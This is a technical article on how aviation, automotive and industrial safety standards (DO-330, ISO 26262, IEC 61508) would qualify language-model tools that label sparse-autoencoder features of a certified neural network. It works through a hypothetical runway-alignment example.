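# Qualifying automated interpretability tools used to produce certification evidence

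## What tool qualification is, and why feature labels might be offered as evidence

Tool qualification is how a manufacturer shows that its engineers can rely on a software tool, for one stated use, without checking its output. Civil aviation has a standard for it, DO-330, and other safety-critical industries have comparable rules. Until now the tools have mostly been code generators and programs that test or check code. Researchers now use language models to write short descriptions of what the internal parts of another neural network respond to, and a manufacturer could offer those descriptions to an authority as evidence that the network is safe to fly. No known certification project has qualified a language model for this use, so how the rules would treat one has to be inferred from the standards and the researchers' experiments.

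### How authorities approve airborne software

A company seeking approval for aircraft software (the applicant) has to show the authority that it has met a list of objectives. The usual list is DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA published in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level and produce records showing this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the same rule in its own guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D*. When the authority accepts that an activity, or the output of a tool, satisfies an objective, the applicant receives certification credit for it.

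A safety assessment of the whole system sets the software level before work under DO-178C begins. The assessors work out the worst consequence a software failure could have and assign a level from A to E on that basis. *DO-178C Guidance*, a web page from Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, gives the number of objectives at each level.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
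|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The objectives are mostly about correctness. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, rewrote DO-178C as an explicit argument and found that it draws a conclusion about safety from premises about whether the software is correct. The reasoning holds because a separate safety process is meant to ensure that the requirements include everything needed for safety. If they do, software that meets them is safe enough, and the applicant only has to show that it meets them.

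This is why traceability matters so much. Under DO-178C, each requirement must be linked to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases for that code and the results of those tests (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*). The links also run from code back to requirements, so that an engineer can find code that no requirement explains. Such code might do nothing, or it might do something in flight that nobody intended.

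### When a tool needs qualification

*DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* defines a software tool as a program or part of a program that helps people develop, transform, test or analyse software, among other things. Most projects use dozens of tools, and most of those need no qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, gives the rule in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020): an applicant must qualify a tool when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output.

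The compiler is a common example of a tool that applicants leave unqualified. It translates source code into the instructions that the processor executes, so a bug in it could put a fault straight into an aircraft. Applicants do not have to qualify it because they test the program it produces. Many have used GCC, a free compiler, on Level A projects, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Complier Clarifications* (2019). A compiler is accepted only for the product tested, and changing its version or settings can invalidate earlier tests. Some compilers also add instructions that cannot be traced to the source code, and at Level A a separate objective requires the applicant to verify them.

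A coding-standard checker, which reads source code and reports where a programmer has broken the project's rules, may need qualification. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, uses it as an example of a tool with narrow credit, where the applicant claims only the objective that source code conforms to standards. If the engineers stop reviewing the code against those rules because the checker reports no violations, any violation it misses will stay in the code, and the applicant has to qualify the checker. The checker needs no qualification if the engineers still do the full review themselves.

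Whether a tool needs qualification depends on how far people rely on it in place of their own work. Holloway and Graydon quote the requirement that qualification provide confidence "at least equivalent to that of" the process the tool replaces. The benchmark is therefore the old process, including any faults it had. Qualification also applies to a specific airborne system, so a tool qualified for one project is not automatically qualified for the next. Under DO-330, the rigour required depends on the possible effects of an error in the tool.

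### Where the trace breaks in a trained network

The code that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the result on, and an engineer can easily trace it to a requirement. But the same code could run a network that sorts photographs of cats. A network recognises a runway because of the values of its weights, often millions of them, which training sets from example data. Durand and colleagues point out that nobody derives these values from a requirement or from physics, and that nobody can follow the effect of one weight through to the output. An engineer therefore can't trace the requirement "find the runway centreline" to any line of code.

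Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, try to rebuild the chain by deriving data and performance requirements from high-level requirements and using the training data in place of detailed design requirements. A gap remains between all of these and what the trained network does. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem partly to non-determinism, since a model that samples its output may answer the same input in different ways. Many language models do this, but non-determinism does not explain the difficulty with a runway network. Durand and colleagues consider only deterministic models and still find no way to map intermediate layers to requirements.

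### Features, labels and the case for automation

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as research that tries to establish what role each component of a network plays. This is attractive for certification because a component with a known role might trace to a requirement the way a block of code does.

The *subject network* is the network the applicant wants to certify. For each input, every layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. A *feature* is a unit, or a direction in the space of those activations, that researchers treat as representing one concept, such as a painted line or a shadow.

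A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that finds such directions. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder learns to rewrite a layer's activations *x* as a sum of many candidate directions, of which only a few are in use at once:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active on the current input, and *b* is a constant offset. Training penalises poor reconstruction of *x* and too many non-zero values of *f*. It does not assign names or meanings to the features, so the result is only a numbered list of directions.

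A *label* is a short, plain-language description of what a feature responds to or does. The *explainer* is the language model that writes the label, typically from inputs that strongly activate the feature. The *scorer* is the model or program that checks whether the label fits, for instance by using it to predict where the feature will be active on new inputs.

People could write the labels themselves, and might do so for a small network. Typical sparse autoencoders have between 16,384 and 262,144 features. At ten minutes a feature, one engineer would need about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half, to label the smaller number, and some 24 years to label the larger. That covers one layer of one trained version, and retraining the network may change the features. Luettig and colleagues describe the same difficulty with tools that manage training data. They write that the obvious way to avoid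 qualifying such a tool is to verify its output, but that this becomes "futile" with thousands of datasets unless a qualified tool does the checking. The problem is more severe for a labelling tool, because the large number of features that justifies using the tool also makes checking every label unattractive.

The closest published work to this use of features is *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), which studies a network that locates key points of a runway in camera images. It aims to close the assurance gap between input and output by examining the features in between. The paper treats a full account of a modern network as out of reach, so it tests necessary conditions, such as whether the network's predictions rest mainly on the kind of feature that ought to matter rather than on accidental correlations. A network could pass and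 still be unsafe, but a failure would be informative. The paper does not set out to show that every feature can be traced to a requirement by its label, which would be a much larger claim.

Some engineers, including Durand and colleagues, would treat the model as a black box. They argue that architectures are too numerous and change too quickly, and that certification should depend on how the whole system performs. In their view, understanding the inner layers may help with debugging but is not necessary for the certification argument.

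How well that position holds depends on the software level. In Durand and colleagues' illustrative hazard table, failure to detect the runway is a major failure, with an allowed probability of 1 in 10,000 per approach. Plain testing could support that figure with 95% confidence after about 30,000 representative approaches without a failure. For a catastrophic failure, the table allows one in a billion, which by the same calculation would take about three billion approaches. They use a statistical method that needs fewer approaches because it samples the operating conditions selectively, but its result depends on how well the sampling model represents the world. Evidence from inside the network would be most welcome at the software levels where performance figures are hardest to obtain, which are also the levels where a wrong label would do the most harm.

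### The runway case

In July 2026 the FAA published a study of almost exactly this kind of system. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through the safety argument for a system that steers an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading relative to it, and the flight management system combines the three results. The study is research by a team made up mostly of engineers at GE companies, and it does not state FAA policy. The aircraft system is hypothetical, and the team assumes Level A to make the test demanding. The network is real but tiny, with layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons, and other researchers had already trained it on images from a flight simulator.

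Paul and colleagues use no interpretability. They build their argument on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to DO-178C's list of objectives for this sort of software. One of these properties, innocuity, means that any part of the implementation not required for the intended behaviour has no unacceptable impact. This is difficult to apply to a neural network because engineers cannot always identify its "parts" and trace them to requirements. The team instead lists the ways the network could fail and guards against each one from outside the network. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They leave the question of whether the argument could use explainability for future work.

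A manufacturer using feature labels would be attempting the step that Paul and colleagues avoid. In the runway example, which is invented, a manufacturer has a camera-based network that does the same job as theirs, also at Level A, but is far larger. Its engineers train a sparse autoencoder on one layer and extract 16,384 features. A vision-language model labels each feature, and the tool then either traces it to a requirement or flags it as unexplained. Feature 2,071 is labelled "painted centreline stripes" and linked to the requirement that the network compute the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. Feature 9,388 is labelled "hangar roofs at the left edge of the picture" and matches no requirement, so it goes to an engineer.

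Suppose that feature 2,071 also responds to the long strips of tar that maintenance crews use to seal cracks. The label is only half right, but the link looks sound, so nobody examines the feature again, even though it could pull the estimate to one side on a repaired runway. The hangar feature, which may well be harmless, gets a human review instead.

DO-178C has no objective that such a set of links could support, so any certification credit for feature labels is hypothetical for now. Its objectives assume that people specify software and then write it, and the committee that wrote the standard between 2005 and 2011 had instructions to stay broadly compatible with the 1992 edition. EUROCAE's ED-324, the first aviation standard dedicated to AI, was still in development in mid-2026, with a target of December. The FAA's circular allows applicants to propose other means of compliance, which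 could include the labels, but Luettig and colleagues warn that novel proposals carry significant risk because the authority may not accept them.

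## Whether a labelling tool needs qualification under DO-330, and at what level

An applicant uses section 12.2 of DO-178C to decide whether the tool needs qualification and, if so, to find its tool qualification level (TQL). The levels run from TQL-1, the most rigorous, to TQL-5, and DO-330 lists what the applicant must show at each. EASA accepts this method, and the FAA's circular refers applicants to the same section. The result depends on how the applicant uses the tool's output, so the same runway labeller could need no qualification for one use and TQL-1 for another.

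### What counts as the tool

The runway labeller is a chain of five programs: the sparse autoencoder, a program that picks the images for each feature, the explainer, the scorer, and a program that links labels to requirements.

*Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) describes a comparable chain, in which one code generator writes the flight code, a second writes another version for reference, and a checker compares the two. Pothon would qualify the second generator and the checker together, because neither satisfies an objective by itself. The same reasoning applies to the labeller, because the applicant wants credit for the finished link between feature and requirement, and an error at any stage can invalidate that link. For example, if the autoencoder finds no separate direction for tar strips, the explainer has no tar-strip feature to label.

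### Whether anyone verifies the output

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) begins by stating that a tool needs no qualification if it plays no part in showing compliance with an objective. Read literally, this exempts the labeller until an authority agrees to a new objective about features. Suppose the authority accepts an objective that every feature affecting the network's output must trace to a requirement or have a written justification. This is modelled on the existing objective that source code must trace to low-level requirements, which are the most detailed ones.

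The applicant then asks whether anyone verifies the labels. For a tool that could miss an error, the Forum expects a check, independent of the tool, that confirms the activity the tool has taken over. An engineer would have to find out what each feature responds to, not just read the label and judge that it sounds reasonable.

Checking a sample of the labels would not remove the need to qualify the tool either. If the engineers check 500 of the 16,384 labels, nobody has examined the other 15,884. The sample may be good evidence of how well the tool works, which the applicant can use in qualifying it.

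Even a review of every label can depend on the tool. In one of Pothon's variations, engineers compare the two versions of the code by hand, but Pothon still puts the second generator at TQL-5 because they judge the flight code against its output. Something similar could happen with feature 2,071, the one labelled "painted centreline stripes". If the engineers look only at the images the labeller selected, they may see only painted stripes and approve the label, without seeing the tar strips that also activate the feature. To avoid qualification, they would need to choose their own images or also verify the labeller's selection.

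Checking a tool's output also earns less certification credit than qualifying the tool. Pothon gives the example of a code generator. An applicant who verifies the generated code instead of qualifying the generator can claim objectives for the source code, but cannot reduce the testing that follows. Qualifying the generator may justify some reduction in that testing.

### The three criteria

When nobody verifies the output, the applicant applies the three criteria in section 12.2.2 of DO-178C, which Holloway and Graydon reproduce.

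- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates verification and could fail to detect an error, and the applicant also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing another process. That can be a different verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error within the scope of its intended use.

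The criterion and the software level together give the TQL. EASA publishes the full set of combinations.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The previous edition, DO-178B, had only two classes of tool, development and verification. Criterion 1 replaced the development class, and the committee split the verification class between criteria 2 and 3 according to how much credit the applicant claims. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) quotes the reason for the split, which is that problems arise when an applicant trusts one verification activity enough to claim relief from objectives that the activity was never meant to address.

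### Four uses of the runway labeller

No authority is known to have classified a labelling tool. The table below applies the criteria to four ways the manufacturer might use its labels.

| Use of the labels | Criterion | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers check every label in full | None | No qualification | No qualification |
| The applicant accepts them as the trace from feature to requirement | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
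| The applicant uses them to justify dropping other tests | 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| The labels decide which features to edit or remove in the delivered network | Arguably 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |

A tool that writes trace links can fall under criterion 3, which is about tools that fail to detect errors, even though it produces an output. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) describes the typical criterion 3 tool as one that produces or verifies an artefact, with credit limited to the objectives for that artefact. A trace is such an artefact, like the test procedures a tool writes from test cases, and it is not part of the airborne software. When the labeller wrongly links feature 2,071 to the centreline requirement, the network already responds to tar, so the label hides the fault but does not create it.

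Two changes would move this use out of criterion 3. The labeller would fall under criterion 1 if it drafted a new requirement to account for the hangar feature and nobody reviewed the draft, because the Forum counts requirements among the outputs of a criterion 1 tool, along with architecture, code and parameter data. It would fall under criterion 2 if the applicant used a complete set of links to argue that the network has no unintended behaviour, and so cut short the search for it.

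Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* gives a clear example of criterion 2 from ordinary software, in which an applicant proves that code conforms to its low-level requirements and then argues that unit tests are unnecessary. In the runway project, the applicant would argue that tests on repaired runways are unnecessary because no label mentions tar.

The answer is less clear when the applicant only reorders or swaps tests. If the engineers use the labels to choose which conditions to test first but still run every test in the plan, criterion 2 does not apply because they have reduced nothing. If the labels lead them to replace fifty tests on repaired runways with fifty at night, the total is the same but they have reduced one part of the verification. Criterion 2 probably applies in that case, provided the tests they removed were needed for an objective. It does not apply if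 the applicant had added those tests voluntarily, since dropping them does not reduce a required process.

The criterion also covers cuts to development work. Suppose the applicant had planned a separate program to reject estimates made in heavy shadow, but drops it because the labeller found no shadow feature. This eliminates no tests, but it leaves the aircraft without that protection.

Engineers may use a label to choose a feature to remove from the network. They can remove it by subtracting its direction from the layer's activations, or by altering the weights so that the layer no longer produces it. The argument against applying criterion 1 is that the label is only advice and does not become part of the airborne software. The argument also relies on the applicant testing the edited network afterwards, much as applicants test the program that a compiler produces.

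That argument is good if people make the decisions and the later testing is strong enough to expose a bad edit. It is weaker if a script removes every feature that has no matching requirement. Suppose the hangar feature also responds to the lights along the runway's left edge. Removing it could shift the network's estimate at night, in which case the wrong label would have introduced a new fault into the aircraft. A network's weights also resemble parameter data, which the Forum lists as a criterion 1 output, and Pothon describes generators of configuration files and parameter data as closely related to code generators.

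The comparison with a compiler is more convincing at Level C than at Level A. Plain testing would take about three billion approaches to support Durand and colleagues' limit for a catastrophic failure, but only a tiny fraction of that for a major one. An applicant at Level C could plausibly test the edited network well enough to leave the labeller unqualified. At Level A, that much testing is impractical and weights have no low-level requirements to test against instead, so an authority would have good reason to apply criterion 1 and ask for TQL-1.

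### What TQL-5 demands

An applicant must meet 14 objectives at TQL-5, compared with 76 at TQL-1. In Lawford's grouping, six of the 14 cover the tool operational requirements and the tool's installation, two cover configuration management, two cover quality assurance and four cover liaison with the authority.

The tool operational requirements define what the user needs the tool to do in the project. The applicant writes them, installs the tool where the engineers will use it and verifies it by testing it against them. The applicant must also validate the tool by showing that the requirements are right for the credit claimed and that the tool meets the project's needs. For example, if each label is required to describe the ten images with the strongest activation, a labeller could pass verification with "painted centreline stripes". Validation should show that this requirement is too weak,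 because the trace depends on everything that activates the feature.

Qualifying a tool at TQL-5 does not require information about how its developer built it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software calls TQL-5 "a full black box approach", and Pothon confirms that an applicant can reach it without data from the vendor. According to the Forum's *FTP1008 Inconsistency between Tool Qualification Assurance objectives and Tool Planning process objectives* (2018), the applicant does not need separate tool plans or standards at this level, and describes the tool in the project's certification plan instead. Secrecy about training data, weights and methods therefore does not rule out a closed commercial language model.

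The applicant must identify the exact version of the tool, archive it and make sure engineers use only authorised releases. This is routine for a model whose weights the applicant can download. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the applicant can record a version name but has nothing to archive, and would depend on the vendor to keep that version available and unchanged.

The applicant must also examine known problems in the tool and decide whether they affect the operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this may be difficult without data from the vendor, but the committee kept the objective because a known limitation might reduce the credit. A language-model vendor could report outages, software faults and weaknesses found in its own evaluations. But the vendor is unlikely to know that the model describes sealed cracks as painted lines unless somebody has tested it on photographs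 of runways, so the applicant would have to find most of the relevant problems.

### Whether TQL-5 is enough for a Level A trace

Under criterion 3, a tool supporting a Level A trace needs no more qualification than one supporting a Level D trace, because DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, which Pothon calls filters. Criterion 3 leaves the other filters in place, so if a coding-standard checker misses a violation, the engineers still review and test the code.

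With a neural network, fewer other activities can catch a fault that the labelling tool misses. Nobody can review the network's weights against a detailed design, and tests of the whole system may not include the rare condition in which a mislabelled feature matters. Labelling might then be the only activity that could find the fault before service. DO-330's supporting material discusses lowering a TQL but not raising one. It bases the decision on how significant the credit is and how likely other activities are to catch the same errors, and advises the applicant to coordinate closely with the authority. An authority that applied the same criteria to the labeller could reasonably want a more stringent level than TQL-5.

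Cofer warned that researchers in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to verify software, imagined a much more demanding standard for verification tools than the real one, and that raising the standard would discourage the use of good tools. Similarly, an authority that demanded proof of a labeller's inner workings might get no evidence about features at all.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, requires the method behind a formal-methods tool to be sound, meaning that it never asserts a property is true when it may be false. Cofer says the usual evidence for soundness is peer-reviewed papers. TQL-5 then only has to give confidence that the tool carries out the method correctly. Labelling has no such guarantee, because even a labeller that works perfectly can label a feature "painted stripes" when the feature also responds to tar. For a Level A trace, the 14 TQL-5 objectives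 are therefore better treated as a minimum.

NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study from 2014 to 2016, begun because formal-methods tools had rarely been qualified. The contractor, Kestrel Technology, and its partners simulated qualifying two such tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk, and NASA released the case-study material for applicants and authorities to use. A similar exercise with a labelling tool would show, before a real aircraft programme depended on the result, which of the 14 objectives are hard to meet.

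### What TQL-4 adds

TQL-4 keeps the 14 objectives and adds 24. According to Lawford, most of the additions follow from one new task, deriving detailed tool requirements from the operational requirements. The tool requirements must describe every function and feature the tool has, while the operational requirements need only describe the functions the user wants. Pothon adds that the tool requirements must give more detail about the tool's architecture, and that the tool must be verified against them.

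In Holloway and Graydon's breakdown, the operational requirements must now be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. The tool requirements must specify accurate algorithms, define error conditions and include user instructions, and tests must cover all of them. The developer also needs formal plans, controlled baselines, problem reports and a process for reviewing changes. The Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms that, for TQL-1 to TQL-4, tools that help to build or check the labeller may themselves need qualification.

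Makers of conventional verification tools often prepare for qualification. Rapita Systems describes qualification kits that contain the evidence the tool's developer must supply, though a kit usually covers only some of the tool's features. Language-model vendors are not known to sell such kits, so what they could provide has to be inferred from DO-330's objectives.

### What a language-model vendor could and could not supply

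Some items on the list are routine for a software company. A vendor could provide user instructions, version records, change notices and a way to report problems. It could describe the model's architecture, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, and a vendor that releases its weights has already disclosed much of the architecture. A vendor could also let an auditor inspect its development plans and quality records, if the aviation market justified the effort.

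A full list of functions is much harder to produce. Under DO-330, the developer must identify any function that goes beyond the operational requirements and analyse whether it could interfere with what the user needs. That list has no obvious end for a general-purpose language model, which can also translate contracts, write programs and answer medical questions.

DO-330 lets an applicant qualify some of a tool's functions without the rest, but above TQL-5 this requires *protection*, a mechanism that stops one function from adversely affecting another. Engineers can separate two modules of a conventional program, but a language model uses the same weights to label runway features and to translate contracts, so there is no boundary between those functions to protect.

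The requirement for accurate algorithms is similarly hard to meet. The vendor can specify how the model multiplies matrices, but no written algorithm turns ten photographs into the words "painted centreline stripes". The model learned to do this in training, and the vendor could not state the rules it follows any better than the applicant could.

Error conditions are also a problem, because DO-330 calls for defined responses to tool failures to prevent wrong output. Pothon points out that many tool errors are harmless. If a code generator crashes, there is no code to install, and if it writes invalid code, the compiler rejects it. The vendor of a language model can specify what happens when an image is corrupt or a request is too long. But the dangerous failure is a plausible, wrong label. It looks like any other label, so the vendor can't define an error condition that would detect it.

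Testing against requirements also differs from the testing vendors usually do. A benchmark score gives average performance over a collection of tasks, while TQL-4 calls for test cases that cover every tool requirement, each with an expected result. An applicant might choose a model because of its good benchmark scores, but would still have to write the tool requirements and test the model against them.

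For commercial tools, DO-330 divides the work between developer and user and allows the applicant to add missing data, so the applicant can fill some of the gaps. An applicant might therefore put the model inside a small program that accepts ten images and returns either one entry from a fixed list of, say, sixty concepts or "unexplained". This tool has a single function, and an engineer could write requirements for it and test it against them.

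The small program would probably not be enough for qualification at TQL-4. Its requirements would describe its inputs and outputs, but a model would do nearly all the work, and the requirements would not cover that model's other abilities. DO-330 has a category for *external components*, meaning outside software that a tool calls, and Pothon's examples are routines for managing files and allocating memory. A language model that makes every judgement in the tool fits that category poorly. The narrower tool would be easier to defend than an open-ended one, but the applicant would need the authority's agreement before relying on it.

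### Why criterion 1 is probably out of reach

If the labels are used to decide what to remove from the delivered network, TQL-4 is enough only at Level D. TQL-3, the grade for Level C, requires the developer to write low-level requirements for the tool, trace its source code to them and run tests that execute every statement. TQL-2 also requires tests that exercise every decision in the code both ways, and 16 of the objectives must be satisfied with independence. TQL-1 extends independence to 11 more objectives and requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome.

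A developer might meet the coverage targets for a language model fairly easily and learn very little. The code that runs the model is short and repetitive, so a few requests could execute most of it. The label the model produces for a feature depends on its weights, which do not trace to low-level requirements. The explainer would therefore have the same traceability gap that the labels were supposed to close in the subject network.

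For this use, the applicant does better to verify the edited network than to try to qualify the labeller. The applicant can let the labels suggest edits, have engineers decide which to make from their own evidence, and verify the edited network as if it were new. The labeller needs no qualification if that verification is strong enough. Where it is not, as is likely at Level A, the applicant has no evident way to qualify a language model for the job and so should not let its labels determine the edits.

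### How the same tool changes level

Pothon states that criteria 2 and 3 differ only in the credit claimed. Suppose the manufacturer's test plan has 2,000 simulated approaches, including 300 to repaired runways, and meeting the objectives depends on all of them. The applicant at first claims only that the labels trace features to requirements, so the labeller falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5.

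Some months later, the project is late. A manager notices that none of the 16,384 labels mentions tar or repairs, and proposes to drop the 300 approaches for that reason. At Level A, using the labels to justify this would mean that the labeller needs TQL-4 and the applicant has 24 more objectives to meet, even though the model, features and labels have not changed.

Feature 2,071, which responds to tar but is wrongly labelled, shows why the extra rigour makes sense. Under the original plan, the 300 approaches might have shown the aircraft drifting towards a sealed crack, and the engineers could have found the cause. Under the new plan, the wrong label hides the fault and also removes the tests most likely to expose it. At Level C the same decision leaves the tool at TQL-5, because the standard requires less assurance where the worst outcome is less severe.

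Pothon says that if the vendor cannot supply the data TQL-4 requires, the applicant may still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and limit the credit to the objectives for the data the tool checks. In the runway project, the applicant would then have to restore the 300 approaches. Pothon also discusses supporting the larger claim with a second, dissimilar tool or a record of successful service, but neither is a simple substitute for the missing data. For a language model in a Level A project, giving up the extra credit is the most realistic option.

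The applicant declares the tool, its intended use and the credit sought for it in the certification plan, so the authority can object before the work begins. The plan is accurate only if the engineers use the labels as it describes. A test engineer who sees a complete trace and writes fewer cases for repaired runways has relied on the labels for more than the trace, even if nobody proposed dropping a test. At Level A, that reliance calls for TQL-4, but the project's records would show only TQL-5.

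## How automotive, industrial and draft AI standards would treat the same tool

Carmakers and makers of factory equipment could use the same kind of labeller, but they would not assess it under DO-330. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, which covers software tools in part 8, clause 11. Makers of industrial safety equipment follow IEC 61508, the more general standard on which ISO 26262 is based. No company is known to have classified a feature labeller under either standard, so I infer the classifications here from the rules.

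### Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262

Suppose a carmaker runs the labeller on a camera network that finds lane markings for a steering system. One feature is labelled "painted lane lines" but, like feature 2,071 in the runway network, it also responds to strips of tar. The steering system has an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of D, the most demanding of four grades.

The carmaker first determines the *tool impact*. A tool is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor cause one to go undetected. Every other tool is TI2. The labeller is TI2 because a wrong label can hide a fault.

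The carmaker then judges *tool error detection*, which is how likely the development process is to prevent or catch a wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence and TD3 anything lower. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The numbering runs the opposite way to DO-330's, so TCL3 is the most demanding level.

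If engineers fully check every label, using images they chose themselves, the labeller is rated TD1 and needs no qualification. If they accept the labels unchecked but still test the car on many repaired roads, the carmaker could argue for TD2, since those tests might expose the fault. If the carmaker skips the road tests because no label mentions tar, little else would catch the error, and the labeller is rated TD3 and TCL3.

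DO-330 also demands more when an applicant uses labels to justify dropping tests, but it bases this on the credit the applicant claims, while ISO 26262 considers how likely someone is to catch the mistake. If the carmaker cancelled the repaired-road drives to save money, without using the labels as justification, criterion 2 of DO-330 would not apply. Under ISO 26262, the carmaker would still have to reconsider the rating, because it would have lost a way of detecting wrong labels. The ISO 26262 approach suits neural networks better than criterion 3 of DO-330, which assigns TQL-5 however few other checks there are.

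ISO 26262 is looser in other respects. It attaches no numbers to "high" and "medium" confidence, and it lets the carmaker count a second tool, or a plausibility check inside the first, as a means of detection. The carmaker could cite the scorer as the check on the explainer, claim TD1 and qualify nothing. That argument fails if the scorer tends to make the same mistakes as the explainer. On Pothon's reading of DO-330, an applicant would have to qualify the scorer along with the rest of the chain.

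### How a carmaker could qualify the labeller

At TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four qualification methods:

- increased confidence from use
- evaluation of the process by which the vendor developed the tool
- validation of the tool
- development of the tool under a safety standard.

For a TCL3 tool, the standard favours the first two at ASIL A and B and the last two at ASIL C and D. For a TCL2 tool, it favours the first two at ASIL A to C and the last two at ASIL D.

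No language-model vendor is known to have developed a model under a safety standard, so the carmaker would probably choose validation for the ASIL D steering system. It would test the labeller against requirements for its purpose, analyse any errors and examine how the labeller behaves in abnormal conditions. Like TQL-5, validation doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data. ISO 26262 has no separate category for tools that can introduce errors, so the carmaker could use validation even if it relied on the labels to choose which features to remove from the network. Under DO-330, the same use at Level A would arguably need TQL-1.

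To argue confidence from use for a lower-ASIL product, the carmaker must show that people have used the tool for the same purpose, in comparable conditions, and that somebody systematically recorded its malfunctions. Widespread use of a language model for other tasks is therefore no evidence that it can label lane features. Even an earlier labelling project would help only if engineers had looked for wrong labels, since errors nobody noticed would be missing from the record. The argument also covers only the version of the tool with that history.

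DO-330 gives service history a much smaller role than ISO 26262, which lists it as one of the four ordinary methods. Under DO-330, an applicant can offer it as an alternative method, usually to make up for missing data, and has to persuade the authority to accept it.

A carmaker may also be able to reuse a vendor's qualification of a tool if its own use and settings match those the vendor assumed. This would work better for a labeller sold with fixed weights and instructions than for a model that each carmaker prompts differently.

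### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts offline tools, meaning those that do not run in the finished product, by what their output can affect.

- **T1:** the output cannot contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code or its data. A text editor is an example.
- **T2:** the tool supports testing or verification, so an error in it could leave a defect undiscovered but could not create one. A static analyser, which looks for faults in code without running it, is an example.
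- **T3:** the output contributes, directly or indirectly, to the executable code or its data. A compiler is an example.

For example, a camera might stop a factory robot when a person comes near. The labeller describes one feature as "person", but the feature responds to high-visibility vests, which all the workers in the training images wore. The equipment maker accepts the label and traces the feature to the requirement that the robot stop for people.

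It might claim that the labeller is T1, because the standard's examples of T1 include tools that support requirements and design but generate no code. Almost no requirements would then apply to the labeller. T2 fits better if anyone relies on the trace, because a wrong label could leave the fault undiscovered until a visitor without a vest approaches the robot.

For a T2 tool, the equipment maker needs documentation that defines the tool's behaviour. It must assess how far it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail, and reduce the risks it finds. It does not have to show that the tool conforms to its specification, which it would have to do for a T3 tool. This is less strict than TQL-5, which requires the applicant to verify the labeller against its operational requirements. The labeller stays at T2 even if the equipment maker uses the labels to justify dropping tests, although the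 assessment should then record greater reliance on it.

IEC 61508 is clearer than DO-330's criterion 1 about a tool whose labels decide which features to remove. Its T3 class includes tools that contribute indirectly to the product's data, and a network's weights are data, so the tool falls under T3.

The evidence for a T3 tool can combine a history of successful use with validation. If the equipment maker has no such evidence, it can provide effective measures against failures that the tool might cause in the product. A separate laser scanner that stops the robot whenever anything comes too close might be enough. The equipment maker would then need no evidence that the language model conforms to a specification.

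The equipment maker has to qualify each new version of the tool, and can reuse the evidence for the old version only if the new one is unlikely to contain significant unknown faults. That claim is reasonable for a compiler with three corrected bugs, but difficult to make for a language model that its vendor has retrained.

| Use of the labels | DO-330, Level A | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
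| Engineers check every label in full | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification | T2, little reliance |
| The company accepts them as the trace | TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3 | T2 |
| The company uses them to justify dropping tests | TQL-4 | Probably TCL3 | T2, greater reliance |
| They decide which features to remove | Arguably TQL-1 | TCL1 to TCL3, depending on later tests | T3 |

### ISO and IEC guidance on tools that use AI

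ISO and IEC address AI directly in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces without changes. The report sets no requirements. It classifies AI by how engineers use it and by how well existing safety standards can deal with it.

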